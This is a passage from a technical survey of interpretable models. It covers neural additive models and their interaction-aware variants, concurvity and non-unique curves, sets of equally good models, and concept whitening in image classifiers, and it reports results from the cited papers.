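On the FICO credit data, this model has 3,901 parameters, compared with 68,000 for the basis model and 262,000 for the neural additive model. Its size advantage over the basis model shrinks as inputs are added, because both models need about 100 parameters per input. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than the other additive models, though they did not expect a clear improvement.

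Luber and colleagues model the curves with splines, which need only a few hundred parameters in total. Training moves the points where the spline pieces join, so the curves can bend sharply where necessary. With so few parameters, they can calculate a confidence band around each curve, which helps a reader judge which bumps to take seriously.

### Finding the interactions during training

A model can learn which pairs to include instead of fitting all of them. NODE-GAM builds its terms from small decision trees trained by gradient descent, like a neural network. Each tree learns which inputs to use, up to a maximum of two, so the model never has to list all the pairs. On Yahoo, the data set with 699 inputs, the basis model would have needed 243,951 pair terms. Allowing pairs reduced NODE-GAM's squared error on that data set from 0.610 to 0.581.

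Sparse interaction networks (SIAN) and polynomial models (SPAM) also add explicit terms for interactions. Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) object in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* that such designs fix the maximum number of inputs per term. For example, a model limited to pairs cannot represent the product of three inputs, however many pairs it includes.

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, remove that limit. Their model is a weighted sum of functions of the form

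σ(α₁B₁(x₁) + α₂B₂(x₂) + … + αₚBₚ(xₚ))

Each B is a smooth step in one input, and σ is an S-shaped function that creates interactions between the inputs. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how evenly they are spread across the inputs, and training gradually lowers it until a few inputs hold almost all the weight. The model then drops every weight of 0.01 or less. If a function ends with weights of 0.6 on age and 0.395 on blood pressure, its other weights are dropped and it becomes part of the term for that pair.

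Madelon is an artificial data set in which only a few of the 500 inputs matter, largely through interactions. SCAN had an AUC of 0.895 on it, compared with 0.818 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.670 for the basis model. Gradually lowering the temperature was essential, since a version with a fixed temperature scored only 0.656. Most of the remaining improvement came from an extra set of weights that lets all the functions share information about which inputs are relevant.

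SCAN also takes little time and memory to train. With 100 inputs, one pass through the data took 0.29 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the basis model with all pairs. With 200 inputs, the basis model exceeded the 24 gigabytes of memory available, while SCAN used about 0.1 gigabytes. Park and colleagues then applied SCAN to 12,502 measurements of gene activity in breast cancer, which form more than 78 million pairs.

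With enough data, SCAN provably identifies exactly the terms in the true function. The proof assumes that every combination of input values can occur. The earlier example of flats with exactly one bathroom per 40 m² violates this assumption. The output is easy to read only when training settles on small groups of inputs. SCAN can find a term with four inputs, but a reader can't plot it in full.

### Contributions that depend on the other inputs

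Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, keep one contribution per input but let the other inputs influence it. Each input has several curves, called experts, and its contribution is a weighted average of them:

oᵢ(x) = rᵢ₁(x)gᵢ₁(xᵢ) + … + rᵢ_K(x)gᵢ_K(xᵢ)

Each curve g depends only on its own input, but a gate calculates the weights r from all the inputs. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the contribution lies between the lowest and highest expert curves. A plot can show this range as a band.

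In one simulation, the outcome was x₁ − ½ + sin(4πx₁) when a second input was 1, and x₁ − ½ − sin(4πx₁) when it was −1. At x₁ = 0.125, the expected outcome is either 0.625 or −1.375. A neural additive model could only average the two cases, so its fitted curve was almost straight. The version with experts recovered both curves.

A penalty on differences between the experts controls how far the model departs from additivity. As the penalty grows, the band narrows until each input has a single curve again. Xiong and colleagues measure how close the model is to additive by the share of each contribution's variance explained by its own input, averaged over the inputs. This share is 1 in a strictly additive model.

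When they compare the complexity of explanations, they count one component per input and leave out the gate. In the simulation, a reader who sees only the band at x₁ = 0.125 cannot tell whether the input raises or lowers the prediction. The same difficulty arises in a self-explaining network, where every weight depends on the whole input. The band still shows how large the effect can be, and a narrow band is nearly as informative as a curve.

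### Mixing the inputs first

A projected additive model forms weighted sums of the inputs before it applies any curves. This is enough to create interactions. For example,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The right-hand side is a sum of two curves, one for x₁ + x₂ and one for x₁ − x₂. Phan and colleagues prove that, with enough such mixtures, the model can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

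The number of mixtures needed can be enormous. The theorem's error bound is proportional to M^(−s/(N−1)), where M is the number of mixtures, N is the number of inputs and s measures the smoothness of the function. With 17 inputs and s = 2, halving the bound takes 256 times as many mixtures. The theorem guarantees only that a good model exists, and training may not find it.

Far fewer mixtures were enough in practice for a problem about mathematical knots. The task is to predict each knot's signature, a whole number, from 17 properties, using data on 243,746 knots. A neural additive model predicted 92.4% of signatures correctly. The projected model reached 93.6% with eight mixtures and 95.9% with 64, while an ordinary network reached 95.8% with far fewer parameters.

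Even eight curves are hard to interpret when each one plots a mixture of 17 properties. Phan and colleagues say that their model does not explain individual predictions. It does rank the inputs by their weight in the mixtures, and software can convert the curves into short formulas. In most training runs, the same three properties ranked highest, and a model that kept only those three was right 78.1% of the time. These results may be enough for a mathematician looking for a conjecture, but a patient who wants to know why a model predicted a high risk needs to know what each input contributed.

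### Proving which inputs suffice

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues find the smallest sufficient set of inputs by sorting the inputs and then running a binary search. With 30 inputs, the search needs about five checks of the whole model, whereas an ordinary network could require more than a billion, one for each possible set.

Sorting the inputs also requires checks, but each involves one small network, and they can run in parallel. Sorting takes longer when two inputs could move the total by almost the same amount. The table compares the method with a greedy search, which tries to remove inputs one at a time and may stop at a set that is larger than necessary.

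| Data set | Smallest set | Time | Greedy set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 inputs | 36 s | 16.3 inputs | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 inputs | 133 s | 3.8 inputs | 408 s |
| FICO home loans | 5.6 inputs | 318 s | 9.5 inputs | 250 s |

The new method was slower on home loans, averaging more than five minutes per prediction. Bassan and colleagues also tried a shortcut that evaluates each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of proving how low it can go. This took five to seven seconds, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting sets on the credit data and 25% on home loans. Developers usually plot additive models by sampling points in the same way, so a plot can miss a narrow dip even though the curve behind it is exact.

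The sorting argument requires each contribution to depend on a single input. If longitude and latitude share a term, fixing one changes how much the other can change the prediction, and a fixed order of importance may no longer exist. The efficient proof therefore does not extend directly to models with pairwise terms, which are often more accurate.

### Accuracy beside boosted trees

Xiong and colleagues published one of the broadest recent comparisons. The first two rows of the table give the best result on each data set from any earlier model of that type.

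| Model | House prices (error) | MIMIC-II deaths (AUC) | Income (AUC) | Song years (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best additive model | 0.558 | 0.835 | 0.927 | 85.09 |
| Best model with pairs | 0.476 | 0.848 | 0.928 | 79.01 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 78.66 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.928 | 78.53 |

Strictly additive models match XGBoost on income but are well behind on house prices and song years, where interactions matter more. Pair terms close most of that gap, and experts close nearly all of it. On MIMIC-II, the differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so none of these models is clearly better.

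Park and colleagues found a larger gap. XGBoost beat SCAN on all four of their data sets with numerical outcomes, including house prices, where its error was 0.452 against 0.471 for SCAN. On classification, the two were usually about equal. Radenovic and colleagues found that the basis model beat XGBoost on the FICO data, with an AUC of 0.805 against 0.793.

All three comparisons come from developers of one of the models being compared, who had more reason to tune their own model than the others. None of the comparisons includes a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one with little or no further training.

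## Equally accurate additive models that disagree about the same data

An additive model's curves show exactly how it computes a prediction, but an equally accurate model trained on the same data can have different curves. Chang and colleagues trained additive models with nine algorithms on ten data sets and found that the most accurate models often showed different patterns in the data. The curves differ partly because each algorithm fits them in its own way, and partly because different sets of curves can add up to the same predictions.

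### Race in the COMPAS models

Three of the models for the COMPAS records had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Each model's AUC varied by about 0.015 between training runs, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. Race had a strong effect on the predicted risk in a spline model and almost none in a boosting machine. It also had an effect in FLAM, a model that penalises every change in height between neighbouring values and so produces flat steps. The length of a defendant's stay in jail raised the predicted risk steeply in the spline model but made no difference in FLAM.

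The flat race curve came from a variant of the boosting machine that Chang and colleagues built for the comparison. The ordinary version grows trees on each input in turn, while the variant always grows its next tree on whichever input reduces the error most. Race has a modest influence on these predictions and is correlated with other inputs, so the variant can attribute its effect to stronger inputs before using race at all. The ordinary boosting machine, with an AUC of 0.743, shows a much larger effect of race. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which version is closer to the causal truth. They prefer the ordinary one for auditing because a flat curve would give an auditor no reason to look further.

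They also argue that models relying on few inputs are less accurate for small groups. They measure this with cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Switching to the variant raised this loss by 0.49% for all 6,172 defendants. For Asian defendants, it rose by 6.48%, from 0.470 to 0.500, which means the typical probability given to the true outcome fell from about 62.5% to 60.7%.

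But there were only 31 Asian defendants. A difference of 0.03 per person adds up to 0.93 over the group, and one person could account for nearly all of that if the probability given to the true outcome fell from 60% to 24%. Chang and colleagues give no error bars for the subgroups. For the 11 Native American defendants, the loss fell by 2.26%. Both groups are too small to establish that the variant is unfair to either.

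Their census data on income give better evidence because the small groups have about 300 people each. Removing race from the ordinary boosting machine raised the loss by 0.15% overall but by 5.61% for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo. The variant did even worse for some groups, with a loss 19.05% higher for the 271 people recorded as "Other". But its loss was also 5.27% higher overall, so it was a worse model on these data.

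### Which algorithms recover known curves

On the intensive-care records, the boosting machine and FLAM both had an AUC of 0.834 and the spline had 0.828, a difference again within the variation between runs. The boosting machine and FLAM both showed the sharp drop in risk at the filled-in lung-function value of 332, but the spline did not. The boosting machine also showed the dips in risk at round values of blood pressure, which FLAM missed.

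Nobody knows the true curves for real patients, so Chang and colleagues made partly artificial data. They trained an additive model on the real inputs, then used it to generate new outcomes for those inputs. The other algorithms had to recover that model's curves. Each algorithm tended to do best on outcomes generated by its own kind of model, so the researchers used five different generators and kept each algorithm's worst score, on a scale where the best algorithm for a data set gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

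| Algorithm | Average AUC | Use of many inputs | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine, inputs in turn | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Boosting machine, best input first | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| XGBoost, one input per tree | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Spline | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

For the middle column, Chang and colleagues add a model's curves back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and record how quickly the error falls. A score near 0 means that one or two inputs account for nearly all of the drop in error, and a score near 50 means that many inputs contribute.

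They recommend tree-based models. Their summed ranks on six properties, where lower is better, are 12.5 for the boosting machine, 13 for XGBoost, 17 for FLAM and 22 for splines. The table gives weaker support for using the boosting machine to recover true curves, since FLAM did much better on that test. The total also counts using many inputs as a merit, and without that property the boosting machine has 11.5 and FLAM has 12. The case for trees is strongest for finding sharp local patterns, such as those from filled-in values.

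Tree models can also learn sharp changes that are absent from the true curve. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, they still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, two of the values where the boosting machine's curve for real patients dips. The neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues dips at the same values, so the pattern may not be an artifact of the trees, but a jump in a tree model is not enough to show that the pattern is real.

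### Constants and concurvity

Even an algorithm with no preference for any kind of curve would have to choose between sets of curves that fit the data equally well. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several such choices in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and urge restraint in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. In the simplest case, adding a constant Δ to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the prediction unchanged, since f₁ + f₂ = (f₁ + Δ) + (f₂ − Δ). Centring the curves removes this ambiguity.

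Concurvity can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of functions g₁, …, gₚ and a constant c, not all zero, such that

c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every case in the data. A modeller can add any multiple of this sum to an additive model without changing a single prediction on those cases, although every curve with a nonzero g changes.

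In one of their examples, x₁ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, x₂ is its absolute value |x₁|, and the outcome is x₂. For any number t,

x₂ = t|x₁| + (1 − t)x₂

With t = 0, the model uses only x₂. With t = 1, x₁ has a V-shaped curve and x₂ has no effect. With t = 3, the model is 3|x₁| − 2x₂, so x₂ appears to lower the outcome even though the outcome equals x₂. The two inputs have zero correlation, so nobody could have detected the problem from a table of correlations. Siems and colleagues found that a neural additive model used both inputs, and that the outputs of the two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

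Real inputs rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, but an approximate version is enough to cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues took a published artificial example with seven inputs, in which the outcome is

y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

Here x₅ is nearly equal to x₃², so x₃⁶ approximates x₅³. A neural additive model given x₁, x₅ and x₆ had an error of 0.528, and one given x₁, x₃ and x₆ had an error of 0.539. The results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so a modeller comparing the two models would have little reason to prefer the inputs that appear in the true formula.

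Such models agree only while the inputs keep their usual relationship. In the earlier flat-price example, 4 × area and 2 × area + 80 × bathrooms predicted the same price for every flat in the data. For an 80 m² flat with one bathroom instead of the usual two, the first predicts $320,000 and the second $240,000.

### Interactions that absorb a curve

Terms for pairs of inputs create an ambiguity even when the inputs are independent. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give this example:

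x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

Both sides of the equation have a curve for x₁, a curve for x₂ and a pair term, and the two sides are equal everywhere. But the curve for x₁ rises in the left-hand model and falls in the right-hand one, because the right-hand pair term contains an extra 2x₁ that the curve has to cancel.

The functional ANOVA decomposition (named after the analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant, a curve for each input, a surface for each pair and so on. Statisticians make it unique with the sum-to-zero condition, which requires each term to average to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever the values of the others. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have a mean of zero. At any fixed x₁, the average of x₁x₂ over x₂ is zero, but the average of x₁(x₂ + 2) is 2x₁, so only x₁x₂ meets the condition.

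Purification, one of the remedies listed in *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026), applies this idea to a finished model. It moves the pair term's average, 2x₁, into the curve for x₁, which changes that curve from −x₁ to x₁ and leaves the predictions the same.

Park, Kong and Kim (2025) point out in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* that the result depends on the population used for the averages. If x₂ has a mean of m, the purified curve for x₁ in the example has a slope of 1 + m, which is 1 when m is 0 and −1 when m is −2. Two hospitals could therefore purify the same model on their own patients and get opposite answers about whether x₁ raises the risk. Both answers would be correct as averages over each hospital's patients, so a plot from a model with interactions needs a label identifying the population it describes.

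Park, Kong and colleagues build each curve from pieces that already average to zero, so they don't have to correct the model afterwards. Each piece is a smooth step between two heights, and the network sets the second height to balance the first. If three quarters of the cases lie below a sharp step, for example, the heights are 1 below it and −3 above it. A pair term multiplies pieces from two inputs, and the product still averages to zero over either input.

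They tested this design on three artificial functions by checking whether the sizes of the fitted terms separated terms in the true function from terms absent from it. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Their network scored between 0.943 and 1, the neural basis model with pairs about 0.5, and the neural additive model with pairs between 0.31 and 0.38. On nine real data sets, with pairs included, the new network's terms also varied less between training runs than those of either rival.

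The sum-to-zero condition determines how to divide a given function into components, but not which function to choose. If x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data, then x₁, x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ are three different functions that fit equally well, and each has its own unique decomposition. Zhang and colleagues likewise object that such conditions do not remove concurvity.

### A penalty on correlated curves

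Siems and colleagues penalize concurvity during training. Their penalty is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of two inputs' curves, taken over all pairs of inputs. If all the curves were uncorrelated, the variance of their sum would equal the sum of their variances. A constant sum has zero variance, so uncorrelated curves could add up to a constant only if every curve were flat. Credit could then not move between curves in the way that concurvity allows.

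On the California house-price data, the penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05. Over 60 training runs, it also raised the error from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this increase small, but it removes about 40% of the neural model's advantage over linear regression, which had an error of 0.728 in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues.

In return, the curves became easier to read. Without the penalty, a district's population and number of households both appeared to have large effects that mostly cancelled each other out, but the penalty made both effects small. The estimated importance of most correlated inputs also varied less from run to run.

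For correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, each input's importance fell into two clusters across the runs, because the penalty pushes the network to use one input and neglect the other. When Siems and colleagues gave a network two identical inputs, it used one or the other arbitrarily. When the correlation was 0.9, it more often used the input that determined the outcome.

The boosting machine does the opposite and spreads credit over correlated inputs. The penalty might also recreate the problem that Chang and colleagues found on COMPAS, since a network that can use only one of race and a correlated input could leave race with a flat curve. Siems and colleagues say that their penalty does not directly force a model to use fewer inputs, and they leave its effect on fairness to later work.

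Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They trained neural additive models on the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. A stronger penalty made the two curves less correlated, but a nonlinear relationship remained, and it was still hard to say what either input contributed. They suggest a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence. The example is a severe one, because an additive model without pair terms cannot represent the minimum of two inputs at all.

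### When different methods agree

A reader might reasonably trust the curves more if several unrelated methods produced them. Di Cecco compared four ways of fitting an additive model to the California data: a neural additive model, backfitting with small neural networks, boosted trees, and a method that reads all the curves from one shared network. The curves, including those for latitude and longitude, largely coincided where data were plentiful and separated only at extreme values. Di Cecco concludes that these data determine the best additive model well.

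That seems to conflict with the variation Siems and colleagues found between runs on the same housing data. Their inputs included totals that rise together, such as the numbers of bedrooms and households, while Di Cecco's included averages such as rooms per household. Di Cecco also compared shapes by eye, whereas Siems and colleagues measured the size of each effect.

Among Di Cecco's inputs, average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. He accepts that the data determine the sum of their curves but not each curve separately, and that the methods may agree partly because they all favour smooth functions. Agreement is therefore better evidence about the curve of an input nearly independent of the others. Under strong concurvity, two methods that disagree where data are plentiful may both have converged to equally good answers, so his advice that at least one of them has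 not converged does not hold in that case.

Di Cecco's main proposal is a way to measure interactions in any network. Take two cases, x and x̃, and swap their values of input i to make two new cases, x′ and x̃′. Then calculate

Q = f(x) − f(x′) − f(x̃′) + f(x̃)

Swapping one input between (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Q is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for x₁ + x₂ and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for x₁x₂. A function is exactly additive if Q is zero for every input and every pair of cases, including combinations that never occur in the data.

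Adding the average of Q² to the training loss discourages interactions without forbidding them. On the housing data, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. An almost additive model was therefore nearly as accurate as one with many interactions.

It was hard to predict which interactions would survive a stronger penalty. Across 20 runs on four data sets, the correlation between the rankings of inputs by interaction before and after the penalty was strengthened averaged 0.25, ranging from −0.26 to 0.81 in single runs. Models that choose their pair terms by the size of an interaction in an ordinary network may therefore choose different pairs from one run to the next.

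This measure also affects how to read the common plots that vary one input of an ordinary network and hold the others at their averages. If interactions remain, holding the other inputs at different values would give a different curve. In Di Cecco's network, the plots for latitude and longitude were irregular without the penalty, changed as it grew, and stabilised only once most of the interaction had gone.

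### From one model to the set of good models

Developers can also train several models and show how much they differ. An average over such an ensemble can still hide a disagreement, as an experiment in Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), *Partial Order in Chaos*, shows. They trained five ordinary neural networks on a function that simplifies to

−4cos(2x₁) − 4cos(2x₂) + 1.5x₃

with a fourth input that has no effect. All five had errors between 0.47 and 0.62, small beside the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. At the point they examined, x₁ and x₂ were equal and so equally important. Four of the networks nevertheless gave more credit to x₂, and so did the average. A standard score of agreement was 0.87 out of 1, which suggests confidence in a ranking that is false. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five.

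Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only the statements on which all good models agree. In this example, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, which ranks above x₄, but x₁ and x₂ are not ranked against each other. They apply the method to additive splines and to more complex models. They warn that comparing a few separately trained models may understate how much good models can differ.

A Bayesian model replaces the handful with a probability distribution over curves. Zhang and colleagues describe a Bayesian neural additive model that draws an error band around each curve, using an approximation that treats the uncertainty in each input's network separately. Under concurvity, much of the uncertainty arises because one curve can rise if another falls, and separate bands do not show this. Park, Kong and Kim instead use Bayesian trees to sample whole models, each made of terms that meet the sum-to-zero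 condition, so a reader could in principle see which curves change together.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, try to map the whole Rashomon set, all the models whose loss is close to the best. They divide each input into bins, so that a model is a list of heights, ω. For fixed bins, the loss is bowl-shaped, and the good models occupy a region around the bottom. They approximate this region by an ellipsoid,

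(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

where ω_c is its centre and the matrix Q (unrelated to Di Cecco's measure) sets its width in each direction. A computer can then search the ellipsoid or draw thousands of models from it without any retraining.

For diabetes prediction, for example, they calculated the smallest and largest importance each input can have across all good models. Blood glucose was important even in the good model that relied on it least. This is much stronger evidence of its importance than a high score in one model.

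The map also shows whether changing a curve would reduce accuracy. In the same model, the blood-pressure curve had a jump near 60. Zhong and colleagues found a good model in which the curve fell steadily instead. They found no good model that removed the jump by raising the curve to its left, and the closest one kept a small jump. The right edit would not always pass this check. For instance, a corrected asthma curve in the pneumonia model would probably fall outside the set of good models.

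Zhong and colleagues also examined a deep dip near 330 in the lung-function curve for intensive-care patients. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. The bin held only 0.012% of patients, or about three people in the version of the data that Chang and colleagues used. Even if a change raised the loss for each of them by 5, an enormous amount, the average loss would rise by only 0.0006. With an average loss of 0.3 and a tolerance of 1%, the loss could rise by five times as much and the model would still count as good.

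This fits poorly with the explanation that the drop comes from filled-in values, since a bin containing everyone given the value 332 should be much larger. The two papers may be describing different dips, or the bin edges may separate the affected patients from the dip. A modeller would have to count the patients at exactly 332 to find out, because the curve does not show that number.

Zhang and colleagues think offering experts several good models is currently the best compromise. They add that a single model with a fixed explanation may be enough to automate a decision predictably, but that someone who wants to learn about the data should not rely on one set of inputs.

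### What readers notice in the plots

These remedies help only if readers know when to doubt a curve. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see how they used InterpretML's version of additive models and SHAP to look for common problems in data and models. Participants often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

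These people work with data professionally, unlike the laypeople who priced flats in the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Showing them more models could make them more cautious, or it could give them more plots to misread. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there are a great many ways to choose the bins, each with its own set of good models, and that people would need a carefully designed display to make sense of them.

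## Concept whitening in image classifiers

Concept whitening ties axes of one hidden layer in an image network to named concepts. It works inside the network because single pixels mean too little for additive curves to be useful. Chen and colleagues tested it on photographs of places and of skin lesions.

The networks are convolutional. Each layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Most such networks also contain batch normalisation steps, which speed up training by shifting and rescaling each filter's output to have mean zero and variance one. Concept whitening replaces one of these batch normalisation steps.

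### Stretched activations

Post-hoc methods often represent a concept by a direction in latent space, such as the direction from the origin to the average image of a bed. They assume that different concepts lie in different directions. If all the activations are far from the origin, however, the directions are nearly the same. For example, two groups centred on (10, 11) and (11, 10) lie in almost the same direction from the origin. Batch normalisation fixes this by centring the data, but the directions can still be misleading if the data are stretched.

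Suppose a layer has only two filters and the data contain equal numbers of four kinds of image. The two filters' activations are (3, 1) for beds, (1, 3) for airplanes, (−3, −1) for horses and (−1, −3) for books. The mean is zero. Each filter has a variance of (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between them is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3, so the covariance matrix Σ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5).

The directions towards beds and airplanes have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which suggests the two concepts have much in common. Most of this similarity arises because the outputs of the two filters tend to rise and fall together, which stretches the data along a diagonal. Batch normalisation divides both coordinates by √5, so the angle between the directions stays the same.

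### The whitening step

Whitening removes the stretch. It subtracts the mean μ from an activation z and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

In the example, the variance is 8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 2 along the other diagonal, (1, −1). Dividing by the standard deviations, √8 and √2, makes the variance 1 in both directions. In the original coordinates, this means multiplying by the symmetric matrix W with rows (0.530, −0.177) and (−0.177, 0.530).

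For a bed at (3, 1), the new first coordinate is 0.530 × 3 − 0.177 × 1 = 1.41 and the second is −0.177 × 3 + 0.530 × 1 = 0, apart from rounding error. Airplanes move to (0, 1.41), horses to (−1.41, 0) and books to (0, −1.41). Each coordinate now has variance 1, the covariance is 0, and the cosine similarity between beds and airplanes has fallen from 0.6 to 0.

Researchers had already whitened hidden layers for a different purpose. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018) added decorrelation to batch normalisation to improve training. Computing W exactly requires the eigenvalues of Σ, which is slow on graphics processors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, approximate it using only matrix multiplications. They start with the identity matrix P and repeat

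P ← ½(3P − P³Σ_N)

where Σ_N is Σ divided by the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 10 in the example. Dividing the final P by √10 gives W.

The correct scaling factors in the example are 1/√8 = 0.354 for the long diagonal and 1/√2 = 0.707 for the short one. After two rounds, the first is accurate to three decimal places, but the second has reached only 0.577 and needs five rounds. Directions in which the data vary little are therefore whitened last. Huang and colleagues consider this useful because a small batch gives poor estimates of small variances. Chen and colleagues adapted this routine, so their layers are only approximately white.

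### Turning the axes towards concepts

Many matrices whiten the same data. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects without stretching, then QᵀW also satisfies the condition on W, since (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW. In the example, another valid choice of W puts beds at (1, −1) and airplanes at (1, 1). The data are still white, but both concepts score 1 on the first axis, so neither has its own axis. Rotating everything by 45° moves beds to (1.41, 0) and airplanes to (0, 1.41).

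Concept whitening uses this freedom to choose the axes. A user supplies a set of example images for each of k concepts, and training looks for the Q that maximises

(average of q₁ᵀψ(z) over examples of concept 1) + … + (average of q_kᵀψ(z) over examples of concept k)

where qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, is the axis assigned to concept j. All the columns must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. In the example, the rotation raises the sum for beds and airplanes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, the highest possible value.

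The sum increases when airplane images score high on the airplane axis, but it doesn't decrease when they also score high on the bed axis. The whitening and the right angles between axes have to separate the concepts. The layers that Chen and colleagues studied also have far more axes than concepts, up to 512 in an 18-layer network. With seven concepts, 505 of those 512 axes have no assigned meaning, and rotating them among themselves would leave the sum unchanged.

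### Alternating between the task and the concepts

The main task and the concepts can use separate collections of images, so nobody has to label concepts in the main one. Training alternates between the two:

1. Take an ordinary training step on a batch from the main task, adjusting the layers before and after the module while Q stays fixed.
2. Update running averages of μ and W, which the finished network will use on new images.
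3. After every 20 batches, draw example images for each concept and update Q while everything else stays fixed.

An ordinary gradient step would spoil Q, because adding a small matrix to it changes the lengths of the axes and the angles between them. Chen and colleagues instead use the Cayley transform:

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, G is the gradient of the alignment loss (the sum above with its sign reversed), and η is the step size. Subtracting one product from the other makes A skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. For any such A, the product of the two brackets is an orthogonal matrix, so the updated Q is orthogonal too.

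With two axes, the off-diagonal entries of A are s and −s, and the update rotates both axes by 2 arctan(ηs/2). If ηs = 0.2, they rotate by 11.4° and keep their lengths. A plain gradient step, Q − ηAQ, would rotate them by almost the same angle but lengthen them by 2%. After a hundred such steps, they would be about seven times their original length, and the data would no longer be white.

*Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform* (2020) describes the inverse in the formula as too computationally intensive for large networks and approximates it with repeated multiplications. Chen and colleagues can compute it exactly because they update Q so rarely. An update, including the search for a good step size, usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and they saw no significant slowdown compared with batch normalisation.

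The concept images determine only how the module rotates features that the network has learned for its main task, and never train the filters. If those features don't distinguish beds from sofas, for example, no rotation can make them do so.

Developers can add concept whitening to a network that is already trained. Chen and colleagues did this by replacing one batch normalisation step with the new module and training for one more epoch (a single pass through the data). Whitening and rotation are reversible, so they discard no information, which probably helps the rest of the network adapt quickly.

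### From a feature map to one score

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each image. The module treats every position in the grid as a separate sample when it whitens the data. After the rotation, each concept has its own feature map, which shows where in the image the concept appears. Aligning the axes during training, however, requires one score per image.

The choice of score can change which of two maps ranks higher. Consider a 4 × 4 map that contains a single 8 and fifteen zeros, as a small object might produce, and another that contains sixteen 1s, as a uniform background might. Their means are 0.5 and 1, so the background scores higher. Their maximums are 8 and 1, so the object does. Chen and colleagues compromise by taking the maximum within small blocks and then averaging the results, which gives scores of 2 and 1 for 2 × 2 blocks.

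Four kinds of score were compared by their AUC for telling images of a concept from images of other concepts. In the 16th layer of ResNet18, the mean gave an AUC of 0.853 for "bed", while a compromise between the mean and the maximum gave 0.906. In the second layer, the maximum gave 0.716 for "airplane" and the compromise gave 0.818. Means suit colours and textures that fill an image, maximums suit objects, and the compromise did well with both.

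### Accuracy on photographs of places

The main task was to classify photographs from Places365, which show 365 kinds of place, such as airfields, bedrooms and libraries. The concepts came from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues cropped each object out of its photograph and used the crops as examples of the concept. They converted four standard networks. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the network's first choice was right.

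| Network | Original | Converted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 |

The figure for each converted network is an average over five runs, with three random concepts per run, and over different positions of the module. No average differed from the original network's figure by more than 0.6 percentage points, and top-five accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. The converted networks were trained for an extra epoch, which may explain the small gains.

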